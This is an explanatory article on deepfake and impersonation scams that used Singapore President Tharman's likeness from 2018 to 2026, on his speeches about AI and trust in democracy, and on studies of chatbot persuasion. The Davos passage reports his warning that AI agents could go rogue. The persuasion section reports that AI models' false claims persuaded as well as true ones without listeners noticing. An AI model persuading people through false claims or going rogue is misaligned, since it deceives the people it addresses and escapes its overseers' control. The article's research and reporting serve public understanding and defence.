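# Tharman Shanmugaratnam on AI, deepfakes, misinformation and social trust

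## Tharman's office and the fake endorsements in his name, 2018 to 2023

Tharman Shanmugaratnam is an economist and former politician who has been President of Singapore since September 2023. As president he has warned in several speeches that artificial intelligence (AI), social media and false content weaken trust in democracy and divide societies. Since at least 2018, scammers have used his name, and later his face, to sell investments that do not exist. These scams exploit his fame, and showing whether they bear on his argument about democracy requires separate evidence.

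Singaporeans call him Tharman, which is his given name, and Shanmugaratnam is his father's name. He began his career at the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, and entered Parliament in 2001 for the People's Action Party, which has governed Singapore since 1959. He was finance minister from 2007 to 2015, deputy prime minister from 2011 to 2019 and then senior minister, a cabinet post for experienced figures, until 2023. He also chaired MAS from 2011. He gave up these roles in July 2023 to stand for president, and on 1 September he won about 70 per cent of the vote against two other candidates.

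Voters have elected the president directly since 1993, but the prime minister and Cabinet run the country, and the president must follow their advice on most matters. He can use his own judgment on a few. He can refuse to let the government spend reserves that earlier governments built up, and he can block appointments to senior public posts such as chief justice or commissioner of police. He can let the anti-corruption bureau continue an investigation that the prime minister wants to stop. He also has a say in some detentions without trial and in some orders under the law on religious harmony. He has no such discretion over AI policy or the regulation of online content. A president who thinks a social media platform is harming the country can say so, but he cannot order the company to do anything.

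The limits on what he may say are looser. Presidents stay out of party politics, and ministers have long held that, on matters outside his own powers, a president should speak in line with the Cabinet's advice. When a new Parliament opens, the president reads an address that sets out the government's programme. The government supplies the content, so a line about AI in that address is Cabinet policy. His many lectures, interviews and panel discussions are better evidence of his own views. The Istana, the president's official residence and office, publishes his speeches on its *Newsroom* page. The entries for events in October 2026 alone include a lecture in Stockholm on whether the world will reach a multipolar order and a panel in Bangkok on "small AI" and jobs.

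A deepfake is video, image or audio that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Misinformation is false content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive, and disinformation is false content that people spread in order to deceive. A scammer who writes a fake article about Tharman is producing disinformation, while an uncle who believes it and forwards it to the family chat is spreading misinformation. Officials use these words more loosely. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Detecting and Responding to Deepfake Scams* (2024), for instance, uses "deepfake" for any synthetic or manipulated image, video or audio, including material for entertainment.

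### Invented quotations, 2018

In the first well-documented case, which needed no AI, somebody put up a website in September 2018 with an article in which Tharman, then deputy prime minister and chairman of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), appeared to recommend bitcoin. MAS called the article "highly deceptive and misleading" in its *Warning On Fraudulent Website Soliciting Bitcoin Investments* (2018), dated 18 September. The next day it issued *Second Fraudulent Website Soliciting Bitcoin Investments* (2018), about another site that worked the same way.

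Fintech News Singapore's *MAS Warns Public Against Websites Faking DPM Tharman’s Quotes to Sell Bitcoin* (2018) reproduces some of the text from these crude fakes, which claimed that Tharman was investing "$1 billion for all Singapore residents" and that readers could "use HIS method to become rich in just 7 days!" To make them look like news, the scammers copied the logos of the BBC, CNN, the Daily Mail, Tech in Asia and The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily.

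One remark in the article was real: Tharman had said that cryptocurrency trading volumes were low in Singapore, and MAS exempted that remark from its denial. But his real view of the product was close to the opposite of the one on the website. In a parliamentary reply on 5 February 2018, which Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore issues warning on Bitcoin fraud* quotes, he had said that Singaporeans "could lose their shirts when they invest money in cryptocurrencies". The scammers invented his enthusiasm but kept the neutral remark about trading volumes, which presumably helped them because a careful reader who looked it up would have found that he had said it.

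People came across the article on social media. The site invited them to sign up for a bitcoin account, and the sign-up form asked for credit card or bank details. MAS told the public to exercise extreme caution, to put no financial or personal information into such forms and to report suspected fraud to the police. It added that bitcoin was "highly risky" in any case, and it had issued an advisory on cryptocurrency the previous December.

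Scammers probably used Tharman's name because he was chairman of MAS, which licenses banks and investment firms, so his approval would look like the regulator's. He had also spoken publicly about cryptocurrency, which made a quotation from him on bitcoin plausible, and many readers would have remembered him as the minister who presented the national budget.

The financial explanation is only partial, because scammers used other politicians as well. MAS issued a similar warning about fabricated comments by Lee Hsien Loong, who was prime minister until 2024. According to finews.asia's *MAS Warns Against Lee Hsien Loong Bitcoin Scam*, the scammers imitated a local news page and asked for payments into a platform that would trade automatically for the customer. Not every fabrication about Tharman was clearly an investment pitch. In Gov.sg's *Fake news websites spread falsehoods about ministers*,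 a short undated correction, the government disowned articles with made-up statements by Tharman and another minister, Ng Chee Meng. The correction calls Tharman deputy prime minister, so it dates from before May 2019, but it does not explain what the articles were for.

By mid-2019 the practice was common enough for a member of Parliament to ask whether the police had caught anyone. Shanmugam (2019), the minister for home affairs and law, replied in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Fraudulent Websites* that people who use a minister's name to defraud others can face a cheating charge, with up to ten years in prison and a fine. Those who only mean to cause a nuisance may be charged under the harassment law, with up to six months in prison, a fine of up to S$5,000, or both. The police also get internet providers to block known fraudulent sites and ask social media companies to remove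 fake accounts. Shanmugam mentioned no conviction over the bitcoin pages. His example of a successful prosecution was of someone the police traced in 2016 for impersonating Koh Poh Koon, a senior minister of state, to promote online courses. A court fined that person S$4,000.

### Automated trading, 2022

In 2022, when Tharman was senior minister and still chaired MAS, the fake articles now promoted "auto-trading" programs, software that supposedly buys and sells cryptocurrency by algorithm while the customer does nothing. In April, the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Fake News Articles Masquerading As Prime Minister* (2022) warned of fake articles in which Lee endorsed investment in Bitcoin and Ethereum. The force's *Police Advisory On Fake News Articles*, issued on 13 July, covered invented endorsements by Tharman of programs such as Bitcoin System. The articles made the investment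 look highly lucrative and almost free of risk.

The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On False Information Related To Cryptocurrency Investments* named him again on 19 November, this time in connection with a program called Immediate Edge. It also named Tan Chuan-Jin, the Speaker of Parliament, who had no financial role. His inclusion supports the idea that a familiar official face was enough. The same notice warned about a fake US Department of Justice website, probably built to steal the logins of people who had lost money in the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

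The police gave more detail than MAS had on how people were led to pay. The scheme usually began with a paid online advertisement in the form of a news article. The article linked to another website, which offered trading in cryptocurrency or other financial products and asked for visitors' contact details. A "representative" of the scheme then phoned them. In November the police added that these callers pressured people to invest.

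That phone call is a notable difference from 2018. A web page that asks for a card number has to persuade readers on its own. If a caller does the persuading, the article only has to get readers to leave a phone number, and the caller can then talk them out of any doubts. This may be one reason such implausible articles remained worth paying for.

In July the police advised people to "Ask, Check and Confirm", and they gave much the same advice in November. They said people should ask as many questions as they need, be wary of a company that avoids answering, and check who owns and manages it. Before investing, people should confirm the company's credentials in three public lists on the website of MAS, which Tharman chaired: the directory of financial institutions, the register of people who may act for them, and the Investor Alert List, which names businesses that the public might wrongly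 take to be licensed. Confirming is the strongest of the three steps because it does not depend on how convincing the article or the caller is. Asking questions seems weaker protection against a practised salesman.

Neither police notice included the number of victims or the amount lost, so it is unknown how much money the false Tharman articles brought in.

### The videos of December 2023

Tharman had been president for three months when scammers began circulating enough deepfakes of Singapore's leaders to draw public warnings. On 11 December 2023 Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister, wrote on Facebook about videos in which he seemed to endorse commercial products. A false claim that the government was planning another "circuit breaker", the Singaporean term for a Covid-19 lockdown, was also circulating. On 29 December Lee posted his own warning, reported by the news site Mothership,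 that scammers turn real footage from official events into "very convincing but completely bogus videos".

In Lee's case, the scammers altered footage of an interview he gave in March 2023 to CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, so that he and the interviewer appeared to discuss an investment platform with government approval. Must Share News' *Deepfake Videos Of S’pore Ministers Circulate On Social Media* quotes "revolutionary investment platform designed by Elon Musk", while the South China Morning Post's *Singapore PM Lee issues warning after deepfake video of him* describes the platform as "transformative" and "envisioned by" Musk. Either one outlet was paraphrasing or more than one version was circulating. At the end of the video, the interviewer urged viewers to click a link and register for "passive income".

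The scammers made the Wong video from a Straits Times recording of him talking to reporters. Must Share News reported that they kept the newspaper's logo, altered his mouth movements and added an imitation of his voice. The newspaper's publisher denied making the video, and the police confirmed that they had received a report about it. Another investment video used the likeness of Ho Ching, Lee's wife and a former chief executive of the state investment company Temasek. It ran as an advertisement on YouTube until Google took it down and closed the channel behind it.

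On present evidence, Tharman does not belong on this list. No traceable source supports the often-mentioned deepfake of him from the same weeks, or the Istana warning about it. The press reports of that December concern Lee, Wong and Ho. In March 2024, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published advice that cited the videos of Lee and Wong and no other Singaporean. The CGTN interview and the Musk platform come from the Lee video, and the Straits Times logo comes from the Wong video, so there is no basis for attributing them to a video of Tharman.

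A warning might exist but be hard to find, since the Istana has 973 items in its newsroom, and Lee and Wong both gave their warnings on Facebook, where a short post is easily lost. The Istana's website carries a notice that government officials will never ask anyone to transfer money over a phone call, but it isn't specifically about Tharman's likeness, and the police website has a similar one. Tharman's predecessor as president, Halimah Yacob, gave a clear warning, though much later. In April 2025, with a general election approaching, she said she would go to the police over a video that used a copy of her face and voice to criticise the government, as reported in Marketing-Interactive's *Halimah Yacob files police report over deepfake criticising government*.

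### The deepfake of Tharman that is on record

There is good evidence of a deepfake of Tharman, but it is undated. *The Emerging Dynamics of Deepfake Scam Campaigns on the Web*, by the American security company Palo Alto Networks, traces a group of scams whose best-known product was a fake investment scheme called Quantum AI. Most of the Quantum AI videos featured Elon Musk, but a handful used other people, including Lee and Tharman. The Tharman video was in English and aimed at Singapore. Two screenshots show him in business clothes in what looks like a news studio. One has the name of the scheme on the screen, and the other has a caption about "the possibility of earning from $8,000". The paper correctly calls him president in one place but mistakenly calls him prime minister in another.

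Their data run to the middle of 2024, so the video was probably in circulation by about then. The number of active websites hosting deepfakes in these campaigns rose from 7 in July 2023 to 175 in June 2024, with a jump in new sites in February, and the video could have appeared in any of those months. The researchers also estimated that each site had received 114,000 visits on average, but that figure covers all the campaigns, across many countries, and gives little indication of how many Singaporeans saw the video of Tharman.

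The people who made the videos generally took genuine footage, added an AI-generated soundtrack and used lip-syncing software to match the speaker's mouth to the new words. After that, the scheme looked much like the one from 2022. A social media post or advertisement led to a web page with a form, and a scammer telephoned whoever filled it in and asked for about US$250 to open an account. Palo Alto Networks traced the process further than the Singapore police had. The caller had the victim install an app whose dashboard appeared to show small profits, and the scammers might allow a small withdrawal to build confidence. When the victim had paid in more and tried to withdraw it, the scammers demanded fees or cited a tax problem, and might eventually lock the account.

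So AI left most of the fraud unchanged. It mainly changed how scammers carry out the first step, which is briefly convincing a stranger that Tharman recommends an investment. In 2018, they used a false quotation under a stolen logo. In a deepfake, the victim sees his face move and hears what sounds like his voice. Deepfake videos are also cheap, with criminals offering them for roughly US$60 to US$500. Palo Alto Networks noted that scammers might previously have had to pay actors.

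It also makes checking harder. Someone who doubted the 2018 article could search the BBC's website and fail to find it, but anyone who checks the video of Lee will find a real interview with the same broadcaster in the same room, and may well take that as confirmation. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recommended examining faces, skin and the match between sound and lips, but warned in the same document that deepfakes were becoming indistinguishable "even to the trained eye". Its better advice was to consider the request before examining the picture, because Singapore's public officials are unlikely to ask anyone to put money into a third party's investment scheme.

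That rule works for celebrity endorsements but helps less when scammers drop the investment pitch and make the official appear to conduct official business. They did this in 2026 with a fabricated Zoom meeting in which Tharman was one of several leaders on the screen. *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) described the region's scammers as working with "borrowed faces".

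## The fabricated video meeting of 2026

The scammers who staged the Zoom meeting told a businessman that Singapore's government urgently needed money and would soon pay it back, rather than offering an investment. He transferred at least S$4.9 million (about US$3.8 million).

The Singapore Police Force already knew of the method. On 6 May 2026 it issued its *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials*, which also covered scammers posing as royalty and celebrities. In some cases, scammers had told people to attend a virtual meeting with the president, ministers and other officials. They asked for an email address, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a copy of the person's identity card. Some victims realised it was a scam when the scammers asked for another transfer, and others when they checked with the person being impersonated. On 9 May the police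 arrested and charged three people over suspected SIM card offences linked to these earlier cases.

The businessman discovered the fraud on 14 May. That evening, the Singapore Police Force published his story in a second notice, *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The police believed the scammers were targeting business people who had dealt with government officials before.

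The scam began with a WhatsApp message inviting the businessman to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The sender used the profile photo of Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet. The businessman also received an email from an address that contained the Secretary's name and title but used proton.me, a public email service. In the email, the scammers asked for urgent funding because of the situation in the Strait of Hormuz, the tanker route out of the Persian Gulf. The email came with what looked like an official letter signed by the prime minister, guaranteeing that the government would reimburse the businessman within 15 business days. He signed a non-disclosure agreement at the scammers' request.

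He joined the Zoom call only after that. If the police account is in chronological order, he received the request for money before he saw anyone's face, and the meeting served to confirm it.

The Singapore Police Force later obtained a recording of the meeting and described it on 16 May in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The supposed participants were Tharman, the prime minister, the minister Indranee Rajah, staff of MAS, Canada's foreign minister and a diplomatic adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates. The investment company BlackRock and Dubai's financial centre were supposedly represented as private-sector guests, and the host introduced the victim as another such guest. The supposed officials gave a briefing on the strait, and the supposed prime minister acknowledged the victim's attendance in his closing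 remarks.

Afterwards, a scammer posing as a lawyer contacted him and persuaded him to pay. He sent the money in a series of transactions to a corporate bank account the scammers had supplied. Later he felt something was wrong and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet.

### Whether Tharman's image was a deepfake

The police were inconsistent about how much of the meeting was made with AI. On 14 May they wrote that the scammers had fabricated the participants with deepfake technology. Two days later, when they had the recording, they called the whole conference fabricated but referred to "some portions edited using deepfake AI technology". They specifically called only the prime minister's closing remarks a deepfake video. They named Tharman among the people whom the conference "purportedly included", but did not describe anything he said or did in it.

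Press accounts differ on whether the call featured a deepfake of Tharman. Mothership's *Fake Zoom call with PM Wong* (2026) reports the police as saying that it did, which goes further than the police did. MustShareNews' *Deepfakes of PM Wong & other senior govt officials* is closer to the police wording. In describing the clips that the police released, it mentions deepfakes of Wong and Indranee with imitations of their voices, and lists Tharman only as another purported participant.

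So it is not publicly known whether the scammers generated Tharman's image or took it from real footage. The signs of fakery that the police listed make real footage more likely. The speech did not match the speakers' lips, and all of it came through one account instead of each participant's own, so the police concluded that the scammers had laid false speech over pre-recorded videos. The police also saw distorted backgrounds and a partly hidden Zoom logo that did not line up with the foreground, which they took as evidence of AI manipulation. The scammers had plenty of genuine video of Tharman to copy, and the makers of earlier deepfakes of Singapore's leaders had worked from genuine interviews. But a wholly generated clip can also be pre-recorded, and the police have not identified the original of any of the videos. The scammers may also have used unaltered footage of Tharman just sitting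 in a call window, which would not be a deepfake even though he never attended.

The single account also suggests that the apparent conversation was mostly recorded footage. The scammers would not have needed software that could answer questions in a president's voice, because a guest at a briefing by ministers and foreign dignitaries would not expect to ask any. They left direct interaction with the guest to the "lawyer", much as the investment scammers of 2022 had left it to a caller.

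### Lips, blinking and the sender's address

The police published the recording with advice they call the 3A approach: Assess, Analyse, Authenticate. Assessing a message means asking whether the source is who it claims to be, whether the content fits what that source would normally do, and whether it asks for something urgent, unsafe or unusual. Analysing means looking and listening for signs of manipulation, even in what seems to be a live call. Authenticating, according to Shin Min Daily News' *Police release deepfake video footage and teach public the “3A Method”* (2026), means using tracking and verification tools to make sure that the source is genuine.

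The second step is doubtful. Victor Keong, who teaches information systems at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, told Shin Min Daily News that it is hard to identify a deepfake from lip movements, blinking or lighting in a high-pressure live video. Yet checking for such signs has been standard advice for years. In The Straits Times' *Experts urge more vigilance as deepfakes get harder to spot*, which followed the December wave of deepfakes of Singapore's leaders, experts recommended watching the lips. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, still lists unnatural blinking and mismatched lips as warning signs in *Deepfakes and the Crisis of Credibility*, alongside the advice to check with official channels.

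In defence of the police, the lips in this recording did not match the speech, and somebody who knew what to look for might have noticed. But the businessman saw it only once, believing that the prime minister was on the line, while investigators could replay the footage knowing it was false. Sound and picture also fall out of sync on many genuine video calls, so a guest could easily put the mismatch down to an innocent cause. Better software will remove this flaw, but the request for money will still be fraudulent.

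Keong advised looking at the whole situation instead. His warning signs include a sender who bypasses official channels or uses a free email service, a confidentiality agreement before any discussion, pressure to transfer money quickly, and attempts to stop people from checking with the institution concerned. Most of these signs appeared in this case before the video started. He also recommended that business people who often deal with government keep a verified list of official contacts, and that companies require a second person's approval and independent verification for large or unusual payments.

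The cases support him. Checking with the real official exposed the fraud on 14 May and some of the earlier ones, but each time too late to save the first payment. The check has to go through a channel that the scammers do not control. The businessman had a WhatsApp message, an email, a signed letter and a video meeting that agreed with one another, which must have felt like confirmation, but they all came from the same people. The non-disclosure agreement probably helped keep him from asking anyone else. Wong's own advice, reported in Shin Min Daily News' *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026), was to verify unsolicited messages through official channels.

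### Orders to Meta, and the gap around Zoom

Before this scam, the government had focused its main effort against impersonation on Facebook. The Online Criminal Harms Act, which Parliament passed in July 2023, allows an authority within the police to order large online services to adopt particular safeguards. The authority issued its first such order, called an implementation directive, on 24 September 2025 to Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025) reports that Facebook was the platform scammers used most to impersonate senior office holders, and that the police had disrupted about 2,000 such advertisements and accounts there between June 2024 and June 2025.

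Meta had until 30 September to prioritise reports from users in Singapore and to strengthen its facial recognition there to catch advertisements, accounts and pages that used the office holders' faces. If it failed to comply without a reasonable excuse, a court could fine it up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continued after conviction. When a member of Parliament asked in mid-October whether Meta had met the deadline, the minister replied, in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive* (2025), that the authority would judge this from documents due at the end of the month.

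When the authority issued a second directive on 27 January 2026, the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) reported fewer Facebook scams impersonating the listed office holders, but gave no number. It added that scammers had "pivoted" to people the first directive did not cover. The second directive therefore extended the measures to other office holders and people at high risk of impersonation, and then to notable Facebook users in general, with a final deadline of 30 June.

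Scam cases that began on Facebook fell by 35.9 per cent in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, compared with falls of 16.2 per cent on TikTok and 10.3 per cent on Instagram, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The directives might explain part of Facebook's larger fall. But the figures include scams that don't involve impersonation, and scams were falling across the country anyway.

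None of this would have protected the businessman, because the directives dealt with Facebook and the scammers reached him by WhatsApp and email. On 17 August 2026 the authority issued new codes of practice, including one for messaging and conferencing services that extended coverage to Apple's FaceTime and Google Meet. The government can apply these codes only to services it has designated. The list that Goh (2026) read to Parliament on 8 September, in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, includes WhatsApp but not Zoom.

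In that speech, Goh Pei Ming, a senior minister of state for home affairs, cited the S$4.9 million loss to argue for much larger penalties. "Imagine what the scam losses would be", he said, if criminals ran the same scheme at scale. Parliament passed the bill the next day. Sun (2026) reported in *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws* that it raises the maximum fine for platforms from S$1 million to S$10 million and the daily fine from S$100,000 to S$300,000. The authority can also impose a penalty of up to S$10 million without going to court. The codes apply whether or not a scam involves AI, as Goh told members on 9 September. That seems right for this case, because a copied profile photo and a forged letter were a large part of the deception.

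The same law allows the police to have a bank account disabled for up to 30 days, with one possible extension, if they suspect that somebody will use it for a scam. The businessman paid in several transactions, so a quick freeze might have saved some of his money if someone had already suspected the account. Abdul Muhaimin Abdul Malik, a member of Parliament, worried about innocent people having their accounts frozen and asked how soon they would regain access, because a frozen account can mean unpaid rent. Goh promised an appeal process and access to money for daily needs, but left the timelines to be settled later.

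### How common this is

Scams in Singapore fell in 2025 for the first time since the police began reporting them as a separate category. The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026) reports 37,308 cases, down from 51,501 in 2024, and losses of S$913.1 million. But cases involving the impersonation of government officials rose 123.6 per cent.

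That kind of scam has since declined as well, as the Singapore Police Force reported in August:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All scam cases | 19,644 | 16,821 |
| Lost to all scams | S$500.2 million | S$410.6 million |
| Government official impersonation cases | 1,772 | 1,363 |
| Lost to government official impersonation | S$132.9 million | S$90.8 million |

Very few of these cases resembled the Zoom meeting. In 94.2 per cent of the impersonation cases, someone claiming to be from a bank, telephone company or similar business called the victim, then passed the call to a fake official, who accused the victim of money laundering. The rest involved calls from fake officials, both foreign and local. Two in five victims were 65 or older. The average loss was S$66,643, and the businessman lost more than 70 times that amount. The totals do not show how far deepfakes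 have spread, because the police do not count them separately in these figures.

### A loan to the government

Earlier fake articles and videos appealed mostly to people who wanted to get rich, whereas this scheme exploited a man's willingness to help his country in a crisis. Keong told Shin Min Daily News that senior executives are used to deciding quickly when national interests are at stake, and that scammers exploit this habit. The story also fit how Singapore works, since the president guards the reserves and might plausibly join the central bank in an emergency meeting about money. A letter of guarantee, supposedly from the government, was persuasive because people expect the government to pay its debts.

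Beltran called human trust "the thing no security system can patch", and the scammers did exploit it. They needed a victim who had confidence in the Cabinet's secretary, the prime minister and the president, and a more cynical man might not have paid. But Beltran's view is a little too gloomy, since a company can limit its losses from one director's trust by requiring two signatures. Goh argued that scams also damage "the very trust underpinning our digital economy". That may be true over many cases, though nobody has published a measurement of how this one affected confidence in the government. The victim still trusted the real office enough to contact it when he became suspicious.

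## His warnings that AI threatens trust in democracy, 2024 to 2026

Tharman's own warnings about AI concern politics more than fraud. He made them briefly at Asia Tech x Singapore, a yearly international technology conference, in May 2024 and May 2025, and at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026.

### Toxic forces, 2024

Tharman Shanmugaratnam's speech *Regulating AI* (29 May 2024) is mostly about how much control over AI a government can realistically hope for. If governments left AI to "the law of the jungle", he said, the largest companies would set the norms for medicine, social media, democracy and even war. But ruling out every bad outcome would mean halting AI innovation, along with the medical discoveries it might bring. He wanted countries to get the most good out of AI, prevent the worst, and accept "a certain amount of bad in the system".

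Social trust was the third of four dangers he listed, after jobs and energy use and before weapons. He said that trust in many democracies was already lower than it had been for decades, before AI had much to do with it. AI could "amplify today's toxic forces", by which he meant the way people receive and absorb information, and a growing distance between social groups that can harden into lasting enmity. He added that democracies did not yet have the tools to protect elections from disinformation.

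He did not claim that AI had caused the distrust. That makes his position more plausible but harder to test, because trust was already falling and might have kept falling without AI.

He also took two views of misinformation. Early in the speech he counted it among the unwanted outcomes that people must learn to cope with, and said they should be taught how from a young age. Later he counted damage to social trust among the worst outcomes, which should be prevented. Perhaps he meant that some false content will always get through, but that a public used to dealing with it will not lose faith in elections. He did not say how much misinformation a democracy could withstand.

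### No solution yet, 2025

A year later, in *Governing AI* (2025), Tharman called it a fact, no longer a possibility, that AI, "together with social media platforms and rogue actors", was eroding trust in democracy. He said they were forcing people into bubbles and hardening divisions, and that there was still no solution. He gave no evidence for the stronger wording and did not say who the rogue actors were.

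He also blamed the people who use AI to write false stories and the platforms that carry those stories to readers. The software does little harm without them. He discussed the platforms' role at more length in another speech that year.

The rest of the 2025 speech helps explain why he expected no quick solution. He said the leading AI companies were racing to build artificial general intelligence, and that their incentives, not ill intent, led them to put speed ahead of safety. He found the idea of slowing AI down, so that the world might reach superintelligence in, say, thirty years instead of twenty, tempting but unrealistic, because some countries would take advantage of the others' restraint. He preferred to regulate AI sector by sector, starting where it could do the most good.

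That approach suits hospitals, where, as he pointed out, developers of medical AI have their own reasons to keep patients' trust. It helps much less with disinformation, because democracy is not a sector with a regulator and known suppliers, and people who spread false stories to deceive voters have no interest in keeping anyone's trust.

### A decline that feeds itself, 2026

At the Davos session "Who Brokers Trust Now?" on 21 January 2026, the moderator asked Tharman about the international order. According to the Istana's *Transcript of President Tharman Shanmugaratnam's remarks at the World Economic Forum Session* (2026), he warned against thinking that things must get worse before they get better, because the world might instead enter a "self-reinforcing decline into disorder". He called this path dependence, meaning that each step down makes the next more likely and recovery harder.

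One of his examples was polarisation within a country, which leads to more polarisation and sometimes to violence. Others were rival powers building separate AI industries, investors suddenly losing trust in reserve currencies, and the climate passing tipping points. He also said that AI agents could go rogue and that runaway misinformation and deepfakes could "undermine trust in democracy itself". He was back to saying "can", but he now also argued that if the damage feeds itself, a country that waits for a disaster to bring people to their senses may find that they no longer trust one another enough to respond.

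He proposed rebuilding trust through good jobs, repeated chances to retrain, and quick help for communities that lose their employers, rather than through changes to what people read or watch. He said surveys show that people who trust each other at home also have more faith in international cooperation, so a better world order has to begin with trust inside each country. His proposal is consistent with his 2024 remarks, because if distrust came before AI, a government should work on its older causes. But the survey pattern does not show that better jobs would restore trust, or that they would do so faster than false content reduces it.

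The day before, he had talked to Ian Bremmer, an American political commentator. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore to face AI challenge sooner than other nations* (2026), he said that the world was least prepared for the global governance of AI, and that runaway misinformation was one of the worst risks, along with AI-driven nuclear war and cyber warfare by non-state groups. Most of the interview was about jobs and US-China rivalry.

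His speeches that autumn had similar priorities. In his Stockholm lecture of 20 October, *Will the world ever get to a multipolar order?* (2026), he listed "building the guard rails to allow AI to progress without disaster" with climate change, pandemics and peace among the problems that countries lack the capacity to tackle together. At the panel in Bangkok on 12 October, he had urged governments to act on the fall in hiring of new graduates, according to AsiaOne's *'Don't fixate on one model'* (2026).

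The warnings are a small part of what he says about AI. He spoke about trust for six sentences in 2024, four in 2025 and half a sentence at Davos. He said far more about jobs on all three occasions, and about health care in 2025. Readers have to piece together his argument about democracy from these short remarks.

### The argument pieced together

People in many democracies already distrust their institutions and one another. AI strengthens the forces that divide them, presumably by making it easier to produce divisive or false content, which platforms and ill-intentioned people spread. Citizens split into groups that hear different things, and their disagreements turn into enmities. The damage is then difficult to repair, because anyone who offers a correction or a compromise belongs to a side that the other side distrusts. Tharman did not spell out this last step, but it is the most natural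 reading of what he said about path dependence.

The argument is weakest on AI's role. Trust was falling before chatbots existed, so the argument gives a reason to worry about AI in particular only if AI adds to the decline.

AI might threaten trust in democracy by changing people's opinions, by getting them to believe false things, or by making them doubt true ones. Writers on the subject often treat these as the same, though evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A voter who changes her mind about housing after a chatbot gives her accurate figures has been persuaded but not deceived. Scammers deceived the businessman on the Zoom call, but he still trusted the real Secretary to the Cabinet. A man who dismisses a genuine recording of a minister as a fake has lost some trust, even if no deepfake has ever fooled him.

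### What chatbots do to opinions

The evidence on persuasion is the best of the three. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four British experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 15 minutes with a partner who tried to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

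Compared with that neutral chat, the AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. Ordinary people recruited online moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards, these debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

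In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to canvassers from a fundraising firm gave about 7 pence more.

The AI models seem to have been more persuasive than the coached debaters because they made more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and lost their lead. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. This is the strongest support for Tharman in any of these experiments, because a campaigner who lies loses little persuasive power and the listener is unlikely to notice.

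But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Two points could still decide a close election if a campaign could get enough voters to sit through such a conversation. These participants were paid volunteers, and the researchers think that reaching people may matter more than skill at persuading them.

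Campaigns already have other ways to reach people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But advertisements can reach people who never agreed to talk with a chatbot.

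Outside the laboratory, people may encounter these arguments repeatedly. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of one conversation at a time and left it to later research to test whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase it.

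This evidence does not yet address whether views harden. If anything, a person who moves 13 points towards the other side's position has become easier to reach. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested this more directly, using chatbots that tried either to strengthen or to weaken participants' existing views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no sign that they made anyone more confident. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that one conversation with a chatbot playing a partisan who defied expectations temporarily reduced polarisation.

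These results count against the claim that AI hardens divisions, but only for chatbots. They are weak evidence about social media feeds, where software chooses what people see and nobody has to argue with them. Tharman blamed AI and the platforms together, and he may be right about the combination even if a chatbot alone tends to soften opinions.

### Deception and doubt

People who make false content with AI often depict politicians. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 entries and found that 58 misrepresented the actions or views of well-known politicians, most often through fake video or audio of them announcing policies or through accounts of incidents that never happened. A collection like this cannot show how many viewers believed the content.

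Doubt can do damage even when no one is deceived. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), which looks at the war in Sudan, distinguishes real deepfakes, which lead people to believe something false, from suspected ones, which lead them to reject what is true. In an older experiment, published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama. It was no more likely to mislead viewers than the comparison versions, but it left more of them unsure what to believe, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. This is close to the mechanism Tharman described, though trust in news on social media differs from trust in democracy, and some would say people should trust such news less.

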